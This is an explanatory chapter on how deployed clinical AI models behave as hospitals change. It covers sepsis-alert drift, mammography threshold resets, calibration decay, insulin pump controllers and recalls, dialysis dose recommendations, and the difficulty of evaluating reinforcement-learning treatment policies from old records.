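The share of true alerts fell from about 5 per cent to under 1 per cent, although the model still worked where it had before. Retraining might not have helped much, since almost any model produces a higher share of false alarms when the outcome is rarer. The medical centre had to decide whether screening 136 people to find one was worth the effort, and Davis and colleagues think it may be.

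### A sepsis model that learned from doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. It damages the organs, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The first version is a logistic regression, a simple learned model that adds up weighted readings to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals began using it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

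Researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the model caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in the same evaluation, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

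These figures come from a single period, 2018 to 2019, and don't show a decline at Michigan, though they are sometimes cited as proof that models decay. The problem was what the model had learned. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained this way can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives figures that fit this account. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases overall, but in 63 per cent when using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 per cent when using only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

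A model that depends on doctors' habits is fragile because habits change. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives a hypothetical example. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model learns to treat the order itself as a sign of danger. Then the hospital adopts a policy of testing more patients. The order is now weaker evidence that the doctor suspects sepsis, and the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), has changed even though the patients are no different.

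The combined effect of many such changes is easier to measure than the effect of one. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* retrospectively tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. That is a modest loss for about nine years without an update. The result reflects changes in treatment, patients and record-keeping together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from treatment.

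### What happened to sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

A new disease is the hospital change closest to novelty in the strict sense, because it is sudden and absent from the training data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

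Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients a day and the model flagged 953 of them, or 9 per cent. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients a day and the model flagged 1,363, or 21 per cent. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent while alerts rose by 43 per cent. Two weeks later, the model flagged 23 per cent of patients.

The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have made up 14 per cent of the smaller total. The rest of the rise, from 14 to 21 per cent, must have come from sicker patients or from the model's incorrect predictions for them.

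Wong and colleagues did not assess the model's accuracy, so it is not known which of these it was. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. Those alerts could still have been useless to the nurses, whose sepsis procedures were designed mainly around bacterial infection. The counts show that conditions in the hospital had changed a lot. They are not a measure of regret, in the sense used for the CartPole controller, because nobody measured how much worse the resulting decisions were.

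The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses said there were too many. The evidence does not establish that the model failed and forced a shutdown, although later papers sometimes describe the pause that way. The model had no fallback of its own and kept running unchanged, so nurses had to notice the problem and managers had to switch off the alerts. Managers could do this at short notice because the model only gave advice, and nurses and doctors could keep looking for sepsis without it.

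### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model that combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. For comparison, they set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

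| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently alongside the new one and scored an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but every site had fine-tuned it on local data, so the study cannot separate the benefit of that data from that of a better model.

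The thresholds show that a given score means little outside the hospital system it comes from. A hospital like Michigan that borrowed Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. The model also discriminated better at the two systems where sepsis was rarer. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* likewise reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. So when the patient mix changes, sensitivity and specificity may change along with prevalence, and the calculation that fixes them at 80 and 90 per cent gives only part of the effect.

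False alarms remain the main complaint. Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold as an alert and found that a hospital had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Old versions also stay in use, because a retrained model takes effect at a hospital only when the hospital installs it. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

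### Codes, records and blood tests

A model can also seem to get better or worse, even with the same patients and predictions, when a hospital changes how it defines the condition being predicted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts for almost six months in 2024. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Under the definition common in clinical research, 2.9 per cent of 198,494 visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, the figures were 1.2 per cent and 0.94. Under a third definition, designed for public health surveillance, they were 2.0 per cent and 0.85.

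Coding practice affects training too. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, took their labels for sepsis and delirium from the diagnostic codes that two German hospitals assigned at discharge. Mislabelling made the recorded incidence vary between years, so the researchers had to choose their training years with this in mind, because a model trained on the wrong years would have learned the coders' habits.

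The inputs are just as messy. Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024), in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, describe deploying a model that warns of patient deterioration. The hospital's records held about ten variables for blood pressure, depending on how staff had measured it and how the patient was positioned, and the team needed two systems to work out where a patient was. If a ward switched to a monitor that stored its readings under a new variable, the model would keep reading the old variables and get no new values, even though nurses were measuring blood pressure as often as before.

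Laboratory assays, the chemical methods behind blood tests, appear on most lists of hazards. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cite assays, laboratory equipment, coding definitions and record systems as reasons a model may not carry over from one hospital to another, but they don't describe a case in which a new assay broke a model in use. If a new analyser reads 10 per cent higher than the old one, a frozen model will rate every patient as slightly sicker, and some healthy patients will cross the alert threshold. It is unclear how often this happens or how serious the effects are.

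The evidence about the timing of blood tests is better. The second Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if no complete blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. At the four systems in the 2026 validation, 10 to 30 per cent of visits with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them. If a laboratory slowed down, for instance because of staff shortages, more visits would lack a usable score even if the test results stayed the same.

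### An upgrade that tripled recalls

In breast screening, a reader looks at a mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Learned software can do some of this reading by scoring each mammogram and recommending a recall if the score is above a threshold. The mammography machine produces the image by processing X-ray data, and this processing can change when the manufacturer updates the machine's own software.

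de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested one such AI reader on three years of past images, from April 2016 to March 2019, from a regional screening programme in the UK. After a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, the share of women whom the AI would have recalled rose about threefold. Had the programme relied on it, the clinics would have been overwhelmed, and most of the additional women would presumably have had nothing wrong with them.

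The researchers dealt with the change by setting a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software. With these thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 women whose cancers the screening programme had found (91.4 per cent), and 47 of 138 women whose cancers came to light only between screening rounds (34.1 per cent). A new threshold was enough, which suggests that the upgrade had mainly raised the scores and left the ranking of images largely intact. This was a failure of calibration, which is far easier to repair than a failure of discrimination, provided that somebody knows about the upgrade.

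Other screening programmes have had the same problem in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 National Health Service sites without letting it affect care, a shift in the data required them to reset its threshold. The range of machine settings in use across the UK is also a source of risk. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) set out to map that range with images of a standard test object that technicians already scan for quality control.

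Changing the equipment does not always cause trouble. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 mammograms to simulate a programme in which an AI replaced one of two human readers. For every manufacturer and site, the AI and one human reader did at least as well as two humans, within a set margin, on every measure. The study compared manufacturers, but a model that works with several makes of machine can still do worse when one of them changes its processing. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the settings used for a mammogram affect the accuracy of radiologists as well as AI.

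### When a warning changes the outcome

A model in use can distort the data used to evaluate it, because people act on its output. Suppose a deterioration model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and misses 20 others who also deteriorate. Nurses attend to the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 50 deteriorations. The records now show 30 deteriorations among the flagged patients, so the share of true alerts appears to be 30 per cent when it was really 50. Sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, when it was really 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent. Both measures would appear even lower if the nurses prevented more of the deteriorations.

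When nurses act on a model's alerts, many patients with dangerous readings recover, and the hospital's records don't show what would have happened without the warning. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it learns that such patients often do fine and predicts lower risks for them. Nurses then receive fewer alerts, and patients whom the old version would have saved may deteriorate.

Sepsis models can produce the opposite error and look more accurate than they are. Under the definition in the 2026 validation, a case counts as sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so the alert itself can help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues checked for this. The recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new model went into service, and because every site had already been using the old version, the switch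 changed only which model set off the alerts. These checks make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one, or one already present in the historical rate because of the old version's alerts.

The strength of this feedback depends on whether staff respond to the model. If everyone ignores its alerts, they don't affect the data, but they don't improve care either. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

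### Four systems after launch

Most of these cases involve one model and one known event. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) examines what happens when no single event stands out. It followed four learned systems in routine use at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months each. All four were advisory, and their parameters, inputs and alert thresholds stayed fixed throughout. System A predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

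The study is retrospective but uses predictions the systems made in live service, between 68,000 and 1.24 million per system. It reports calibration as a slope and an intercept, which come from fitting a line between predicted and actual risk on the log-odds scale. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a negative intercept generally means they are too high. The table gives each figure at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

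| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

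If the slope and intercept belong to the same fitted line, then in System A's later period a predicted risk of 80 per cent corresponded to an actual risk of about 65 per cent, and a predicted 10 per cent to about 13. Doctors who used the predictions to decide whom to move to intensive care would have seen high risks overstated and low risks understated, even though the AUROC had fallen by only 0.04.

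Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before discrimination. The evidence is good for Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell clearly in the first six months while their AUROCs barely moved. The average across the four systems showed the same pattern when he redefined the early period as three or nine months. System D fits less well, because its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the early period, and it ended with the largest loss of discrimination and the smallest loss of slope.

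Other signals changed before calibration did or at the same time. More of the expected inputs were missing at prediction time, and data arrived later. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and incomplete nursing notes. Kopanitsa related each system's calibration slope to these signals and to changes in the patients. The standardised coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs. For patient demographics, they were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from no association.

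The patients in this organisation hardly changed, so these results don't prove that workflow matters more than patients do. The outcome rate for System A, for example, stayed between 8.7 and 9.1 per cent, and the ranges for the others were almost as narrow. Researchers can't find a strong effect from something that stayed nearly constant. In a hospital that opened a cancer centre, the ranking might well be reversed. Kopanitsa also warns against concluding that population change is irrelevant.

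The associations have other limits. Missing data rose while calibration fell, but two quantities that drift steadily over the same months will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The main statistical model includes a term for time, which partly addresses this, but four systems over at most 24 months provide fewer than 100 monthly data points. All four systems belong to the same organisation, and they are anonymous, so outsiders can't look up what else happened to them. Part of the early decline may reflect the move from retrospective data to live operation rather than a change over time. Davis and colleagues point out that this move can affect a model because some inputs arrive later or in a different form. That would explain a drop at launch, though not the further decline after six months.

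### Models that held up

Not all models get worse over time. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of their two German hospitals, using records from earlier years, and tested them on later years up to 2021. None of the six models showed a significant difference in AUROC between years. The kidney model at one hospital, for instance, scored 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic either, whereas those from the Epic model in the United States did.

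Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, which agrees with Kopanitsa's finding that it can change while discrimination remains stable. To test whether the shift mattered, the German team calculated net benefit, which counts true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. They found no significant difference between years at the thresholds of interest. A measurable shift in calibration may therefore make no practical difference if few patients are close to the threshold.

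Two features of the study favour a finding of stability. It used stored records, in which late results have had time to arrive, so it could not reproduce the missing and delayed inputs that accompanied the decline in Kopanitsa's systems. Some of the researchers also work for Dedalus HealthCare, which sells hospital software. Neither is a reason to dismiss the result, especially as Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report that their models' average AUROC had fallen by only 0.6 percentage points when the models moved from retrospective data to live use.

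Some models have stayed steady in live use. At Vanderbilt, a model for predicting readmission within 30 days, developed in Ontario and then calibrated locally, kept its calibration from January 2018 to March 2022, with at most a hint of drift in the final year. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues tracked the second Epic model weekly for six months and detected no drift, but that is a short time and nobody was acting on the model's scores.

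These records allow a first rough estimate of *f*, the yearly number of harmful changes in the case for adaptation. The Vanderbilt suicide model went through one abrupt change in 26 months, and the readmission model had none in 51, but two models at one hospital are weak evidence for a general rate. More importantly, people had planned several of the worst changes. Vanderbilt chose to extend its suicide model to more patients, and somebody scheduled the upgrade of the mammography machines. Balloch's argument that adaptation spares people from having to list changes in advance is strongest for a pandemic. It is much weaker for a scheduled upgrade, where a call to the team running the model would have given them time to check the threshold. Neither Balloch's argument nor the case for advance notice deals with a system like Kopanitsa's System A, whose calibration worsened gradually over months,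 so that an engineer could not have named a day when it broke.

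## What do automatic dosing systems do when a patient changes?

When an automatic dosing system makes an error, the patient gets the wrong dose. The patient's response then affects the next reading, so the error can shrink or grow from one dose to the next. A risk model, by contrast, can stay wrong for months without harming anyone, as long as doctors and nurses make up their own minds.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need it from injections or a pump. Suppose a person's glucose is 12 mmol/L, the target is 6, and a controller assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. It gives 3 units. If the controller assumes a fall of *a* per unit and the real fall is *b*, then once the dose has finished working, a gap of *g* above the target becomes:

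g × (1 − b/a)

During an infection, insulin often works less well. If *b* is 1, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, and the next dose halves it again. The controller gets close to the target late, but it needs no information about the infection to do so. During exercise, insulin works more strongly. If *b* is 3, glucose falls by 9, to 3 mmol/L, which is below the usual lower limit of 3.9 and can leave a person confused. The controller can't remove insulin it has already given, so it can only stop dosing while the person eats something sugary.

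Dosing is harder because insulin works over several hours. If a quarter of the effect of those 3 units has appeared after an hour, glucose is 10.5, and a controller that ignored the effect still to come would add 2.25 units. Together the two doses would bring glucose down to 1.5, even though the controller had the right value for *a*. Insulin pumps therefore continually estimate how much insulin is still active.

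Dosing systems differ in how much of their policy is learned from data, and the most fully learned ones have made the least progress toward clinical use.

| System | What comes from data | Acts or advises | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | A few personal settings within an engineered rule | Acts, but users announce meals | Routine |
| Anemia Control Model | A neural network that predicts the response to each dose | Advises | Routine in some dialysis clinics |
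| AI Clinician for sepsis | The whole policy | Designed to advise | Research only |
| Vasopressin rule for septic shock | The whole policy | Designed to advise | Research only |
| Learned insulin dosing | The whole policy or most of it | Mostly advises | Small trials and simulation |

### Inside an insulin pump

Omnipod 5 is a small insulin pump, or Pod, that the wearer sticks to the skin. Every five minutes, a separate sensor measures glucose and sends the reading to the Pod. After each reading, the Pod's algorithm uses recent readings and the insulin still active to forecast glucose over the next hour, then picks a tiny dose that should bring the forecast close to the target. Fixed limits cap the insulin it can give, and it pauses delivery when glucose is low or falling toward a low level.

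This method, model predictive control, resembles the CartPole controller that simulated each push before choosing one. Tandem's t:slim X2 pump uses it too. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G has a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which in its basic form adds up three terms:

dose rate = K₁ × (current gap) + K₂ × (sum of past gaps) + K₃ × (rate of change of the gap)

The gap is the difference between measured glucose and the target. The middle term raises the dose when glucose has stayed high for a long time, and the last term responds to a rapid rise before glucose gets very high. Engineers wrote the rule in both designs.

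Omnipod 5's dosing rule is fixed, but the baseline rate within it adapts to the user. Each time the user fits a new Pod, about every three days, the system recalculates this rate from the insulin they have needed recently. The same safety limits still apply. This adaptation suits a teenager whose needs rise over months, but it is far too slow for an hour-long run, which the system has to handle through feedback and its limits.

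### Exercise, illness and missed meals

Users can turn on an activity setting that raises the pump's glucose target and reduces insulin delivery, and it works best when turned on well before exercise. Without it, the controller detects only that glucose is falling. It can pause delivery, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. Exercise after a meal is especially difficult, as *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* explains, because the system has to handle glucose arriving from the food and, soon afterwards, muscles taking up more of it. Illness usually raises glucose, and the pump responds by giving more insulin until it reaches its limits.

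Meals are the main reason insulin dosing systems are not fully automatic. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, most commercial products are hybrids that automate background insulin but depend on users to enter what they eat. People often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or forget to enter them.

A 2020 trial by Palisaitis and colleagues tested how automatic insulin dosing performs when a patient doesn't announce a meal. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* gives the results for the four hours after lunch. Participants spent 20.5 per cent of that time in the target glucose range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L with an ordinary pump and 25.0 per cent with an automatic controller, which was not a significant improvement. Adding software that detected the meal from glucose readings raised the figure to 40.9 per cent, significantly better than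 the ordinary pump. Even with this software, participants spent 58 per cent of the period above the range, because it can detect a meal only after glucose has risen, and insulin then takes hours to work.

The choice of algorithm also seems to matter. *The CRUMB study* gave small breakfasts, with 30 grams of carbohydrate, to 20 young people who used either the MiniMed 780G or the Tandem pump. When nobody announced the meal to the pump, glucose rose less over two hours and reached a lower peak with the MiniMed's PID controller than with the Tandem. After four hours, the difference was no longer significant. The participants were apparently already using their systems, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. An ordinary lunch would also be a harder test.

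### When the sensor or pump is at fault

If the sensor stops sending readings, Omnipod 5 switches after about 20 minutes to a steady background rate, the lower of the user's programmed rate and its own calculated one. This protects against an overdose, but insulin delivery no longer adjusts to glucose. A sensor that keeps sending wrong readings is more dangerous, because the controller keeps using them to set doses.

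A pump can also fail in ways the algorithm does not measure. In a recall of certain Omnipod 5 Pods, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warned that insulin could leak inside the Pod without setting off an alarm. Trade site Medical Device Network reported 18 serious adverse events linked to the defect, a small tear in the internal tubing. In the formula above, a bad leak puts *b* close to zero, so the gap hardly closes however often the controller doses. The system keeps increasing delivery until it reaches its maximum. If glucose stays high at that level, the system may display an alert that asks the user to investigate. The cap on insulin therefore also works as a crude detector of change, although the alert cannot distinguish a leak from an illness.

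The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) covers Medtronic's MiniMed Paradigm, 600 and 700 series pumps, which can deliver too much or too little insulin when the wearer raises or lowers them. The recall began in February 2026. An algorithm without data on the pump's height cannot detect why the same command can have different effects.

Software defects have produced errors toward both too much insulin and too little. According to an FDA recall record, one combination of Tandem pump software and glucose sensor could cause an unexpected automatic dose that pushes glucose too low. Another fault could make a Tandem pump detect a vibration motor failure when the motor was fine. The pump would then stop delivering insulin and end the sensor session, according to the FDA record. The agency put this recall in Class I, its most serious category. Such a false alarm is dangerous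 because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin.

### A neural network that recommends doses in dialysis

Healthy kidneys release a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Most patients on dialysis need an erythropoiesis-stimulating agent (ESA), a drug that replaces this hormone, usually with iron. Too little ESA leaves them anaemic, and high doses carry a greater risk of strokes and blood clots. Doctors measure haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and adjust the dose accordingly. Since red cells live for months, the full effect of a dose appears long after the patient receives it.

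The Anemia Control Model, made by the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care, recommends these doses once a month. Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues describe how it works in *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (2024). A neural network uses about four months of haemoglobin results, recent doses and other measurements to predict the patient's future haemoglobin under many possible doses. A separate step scores each prediction against clinical targets and recommends the dose with the highest score. The kidney specialist then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

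The system also gives no recommendation if the dose records contain errors, such as a wrong unit, or if the patient has missed many treatments in the previous four months. The specialist has to catch any other changes that would make the prediction unreliable.

The model has European certification as a medical device. *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* reports that it has been used in more than 100 dialysis centres since 2013, and cites observational evidence of a 25 per cent reduction in ESA use. Garbelli and colleagues compared patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65 per cent of the model's recommendations with patients at Fresenius clinics without the model. After matching, each group had about 1,950 patients. The first group had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years and the second had 86.7, a difference of about one admission a year for every eight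 patients. Survival did not differ significantly.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Doctors probably rejected more recommendations for unusual patients, so the model group may contain the easier cases. Matching also left large differences between the groups. Dialysis through a catheter or graft leads to more admissions than dialysis through a surgically joined vein and artery, and 22 per cent of the model group had a catheter or graft, compared with 34 per cent of the reference group. About 75 per cent of the model group had haemodiafiltration, a more intensive form of dialysis, compared with about 20 per cent of the reference group. Garbelli and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result, but they could not adjust for it because the clinics with the model were largely the ones that favoured haemodiafiltration. They work for Fresenius, which sells the model and runs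 the clinics.

There is little evidence on what happens when the patient or the drug changes. The study excluded anyone who had cancer or a blood transfusion in the first six months, which left out many of the patients whose needs had shifted most abruptly. Drugs also change. In Qatar, administrative decisions raised the share of patients on the ESA darbepoetin from 37 per cent in 2015 to 80 per cent in 2018, according to *Effects of novel anemia nurse manager program on hemodialysis*. ESAs stay in the blood for different lengths of time (*ESA, Iron Therapy and New Drugs*), so a model that has learned the response to one may misjudge the response to another. *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin* (Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier Fresenius predictor that covered darbepoetin and iron specifically.

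The current model's inputs include codes for the drugs a patient has received, which should help it tell the drugs apart. Garbelli and colleagues do not report its accuracy before and after a clinic switches drugs. Because tests are monthly and the response to a dose is slow, a systematic error could take several doses to become obvious.

### Learning a treatment from old records

Reinforcement learning could in principle combine predicting a patient's response with choosing a dose, by learning which treatments lead to survival. Experimenting on patients to learn this is not acceptable, so researchers train these systems on records of what doctors did.

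The best-known example is the AI Clinician, published in 2018 for treating sepsis in intensive care. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their measurements. Every four hours, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward is survival at 90 days. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13 to around 5 per cent.

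*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which appeared several months before the AI Clinician, reported experiments in which learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no examples of very sick patients who went untreated, so it rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Anthony Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote the paper.

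The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with a standard algorithm that starts from random points. When they repeated the process on the same data with new starting points, the new policy matched the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

The obvious check is to look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends and see how they fared. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. In its basic form, importance sampling, each patient's outcome gets a weight:

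w = product over all decisions of π_new(a|s) / π_doctor(a|s)

Here π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and π_doctor(a|s) is the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that state. The policy's estimated value is the average of w times the outcome.

Suppose doctors made two decisions for each of 100 patients and gave a drug 20 per cent of the time at each decision, while the new policy would always give it. In the estimate of survival under the new policy, a patient who received the drug both times has a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.2 = 25, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The estimate therefore depends on only about four patients. If three of the four survived, estimated survival is 75 per cent, and one more death would make it 50 per cent. With five decisions instead of two, only one patient in 3,125 would count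 on average.

Researchers summarise the problem with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 4 in this example. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that a real sepsis evaluation, by Lee and colleagues (2024), had an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) obtained 93.6 out of 44,894 patients in a stroke registry, or 0.21 per cent, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent.

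Other methods reduce the instability but introduce bias. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Another method simulates the new policy in a model of how patients respond, but the result can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount of 0.95 per step over an average of 13 steps. The doctors' policy, under which 21 per cent of patients died, is worth 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or about 30. A policy under which everyone survived would be worth about 50. The simulation valued the learned policy at about 70, as if every patient would survive and leave intensive care within about a day.

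Researchers can prefer policies with a larger effective sample size, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) considers both this and estimated value when choosing between candidates. This favours policies close to existing practice, which are easier to evaluate but have less room to improve on it. Old records are also limited when a hospital changes, because even a perfect evaluation would describe the patients and treatments from the years when staff collected the data.

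### The AI Clinician's critics

Jeter and colleagues published a detailed critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. One of their objections was that, under the same kind of evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors. The AI Clinician's designers replied the same year, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), that this policy matches only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients were the healthiest. They pointed out that the AI Clinician recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors give on average, so it can't be benefiting from the same bias.

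The reply explains the odd result but also concedes that the method can score a policy on an unrepresentative group. A policy that gives some drugs can also match patients who differ from the rest in some other way.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients change. When they simulated patients under the doctors' policy, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent in reality. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under ordinary treatment, but it does not test the treatments the AI Clinician would choose instead.

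The designers addressed whether those treatments were too unusual by noting that they had barred rare actions. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5 per cent of the time or less in the other 237. Patients had an average of about 14 decisions each, so even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each decision, only about one complete history in 16,000 would match the policy.

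Despite the tone of the exchange, Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that four-hour steps were coarse and that off-policy evaluation is very difficult. They also described their system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective testing before any clinical use.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In a more recent study of this single decision, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

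The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). When doctors' actions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 27 per cent).

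Doctors and the rule agree more often on one yes-or-no decision than they would on 25 combinations of doses. Even so, of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin from doctors and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338, or 14 per cent, received it in the hour the rule recommended. In the Californian patients held out for testing, the rule's estimated advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

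Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use the study to teach clinicians how to appraise such work. They question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Over many hours, the small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for a death. The 14 hourly measurements of each patient left out antibiotics and whether surgeons had dealt with the source of infection. The simple rules used for comparison were also weak. One took effect only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, although guidelines mention 0.25 to 0.5.

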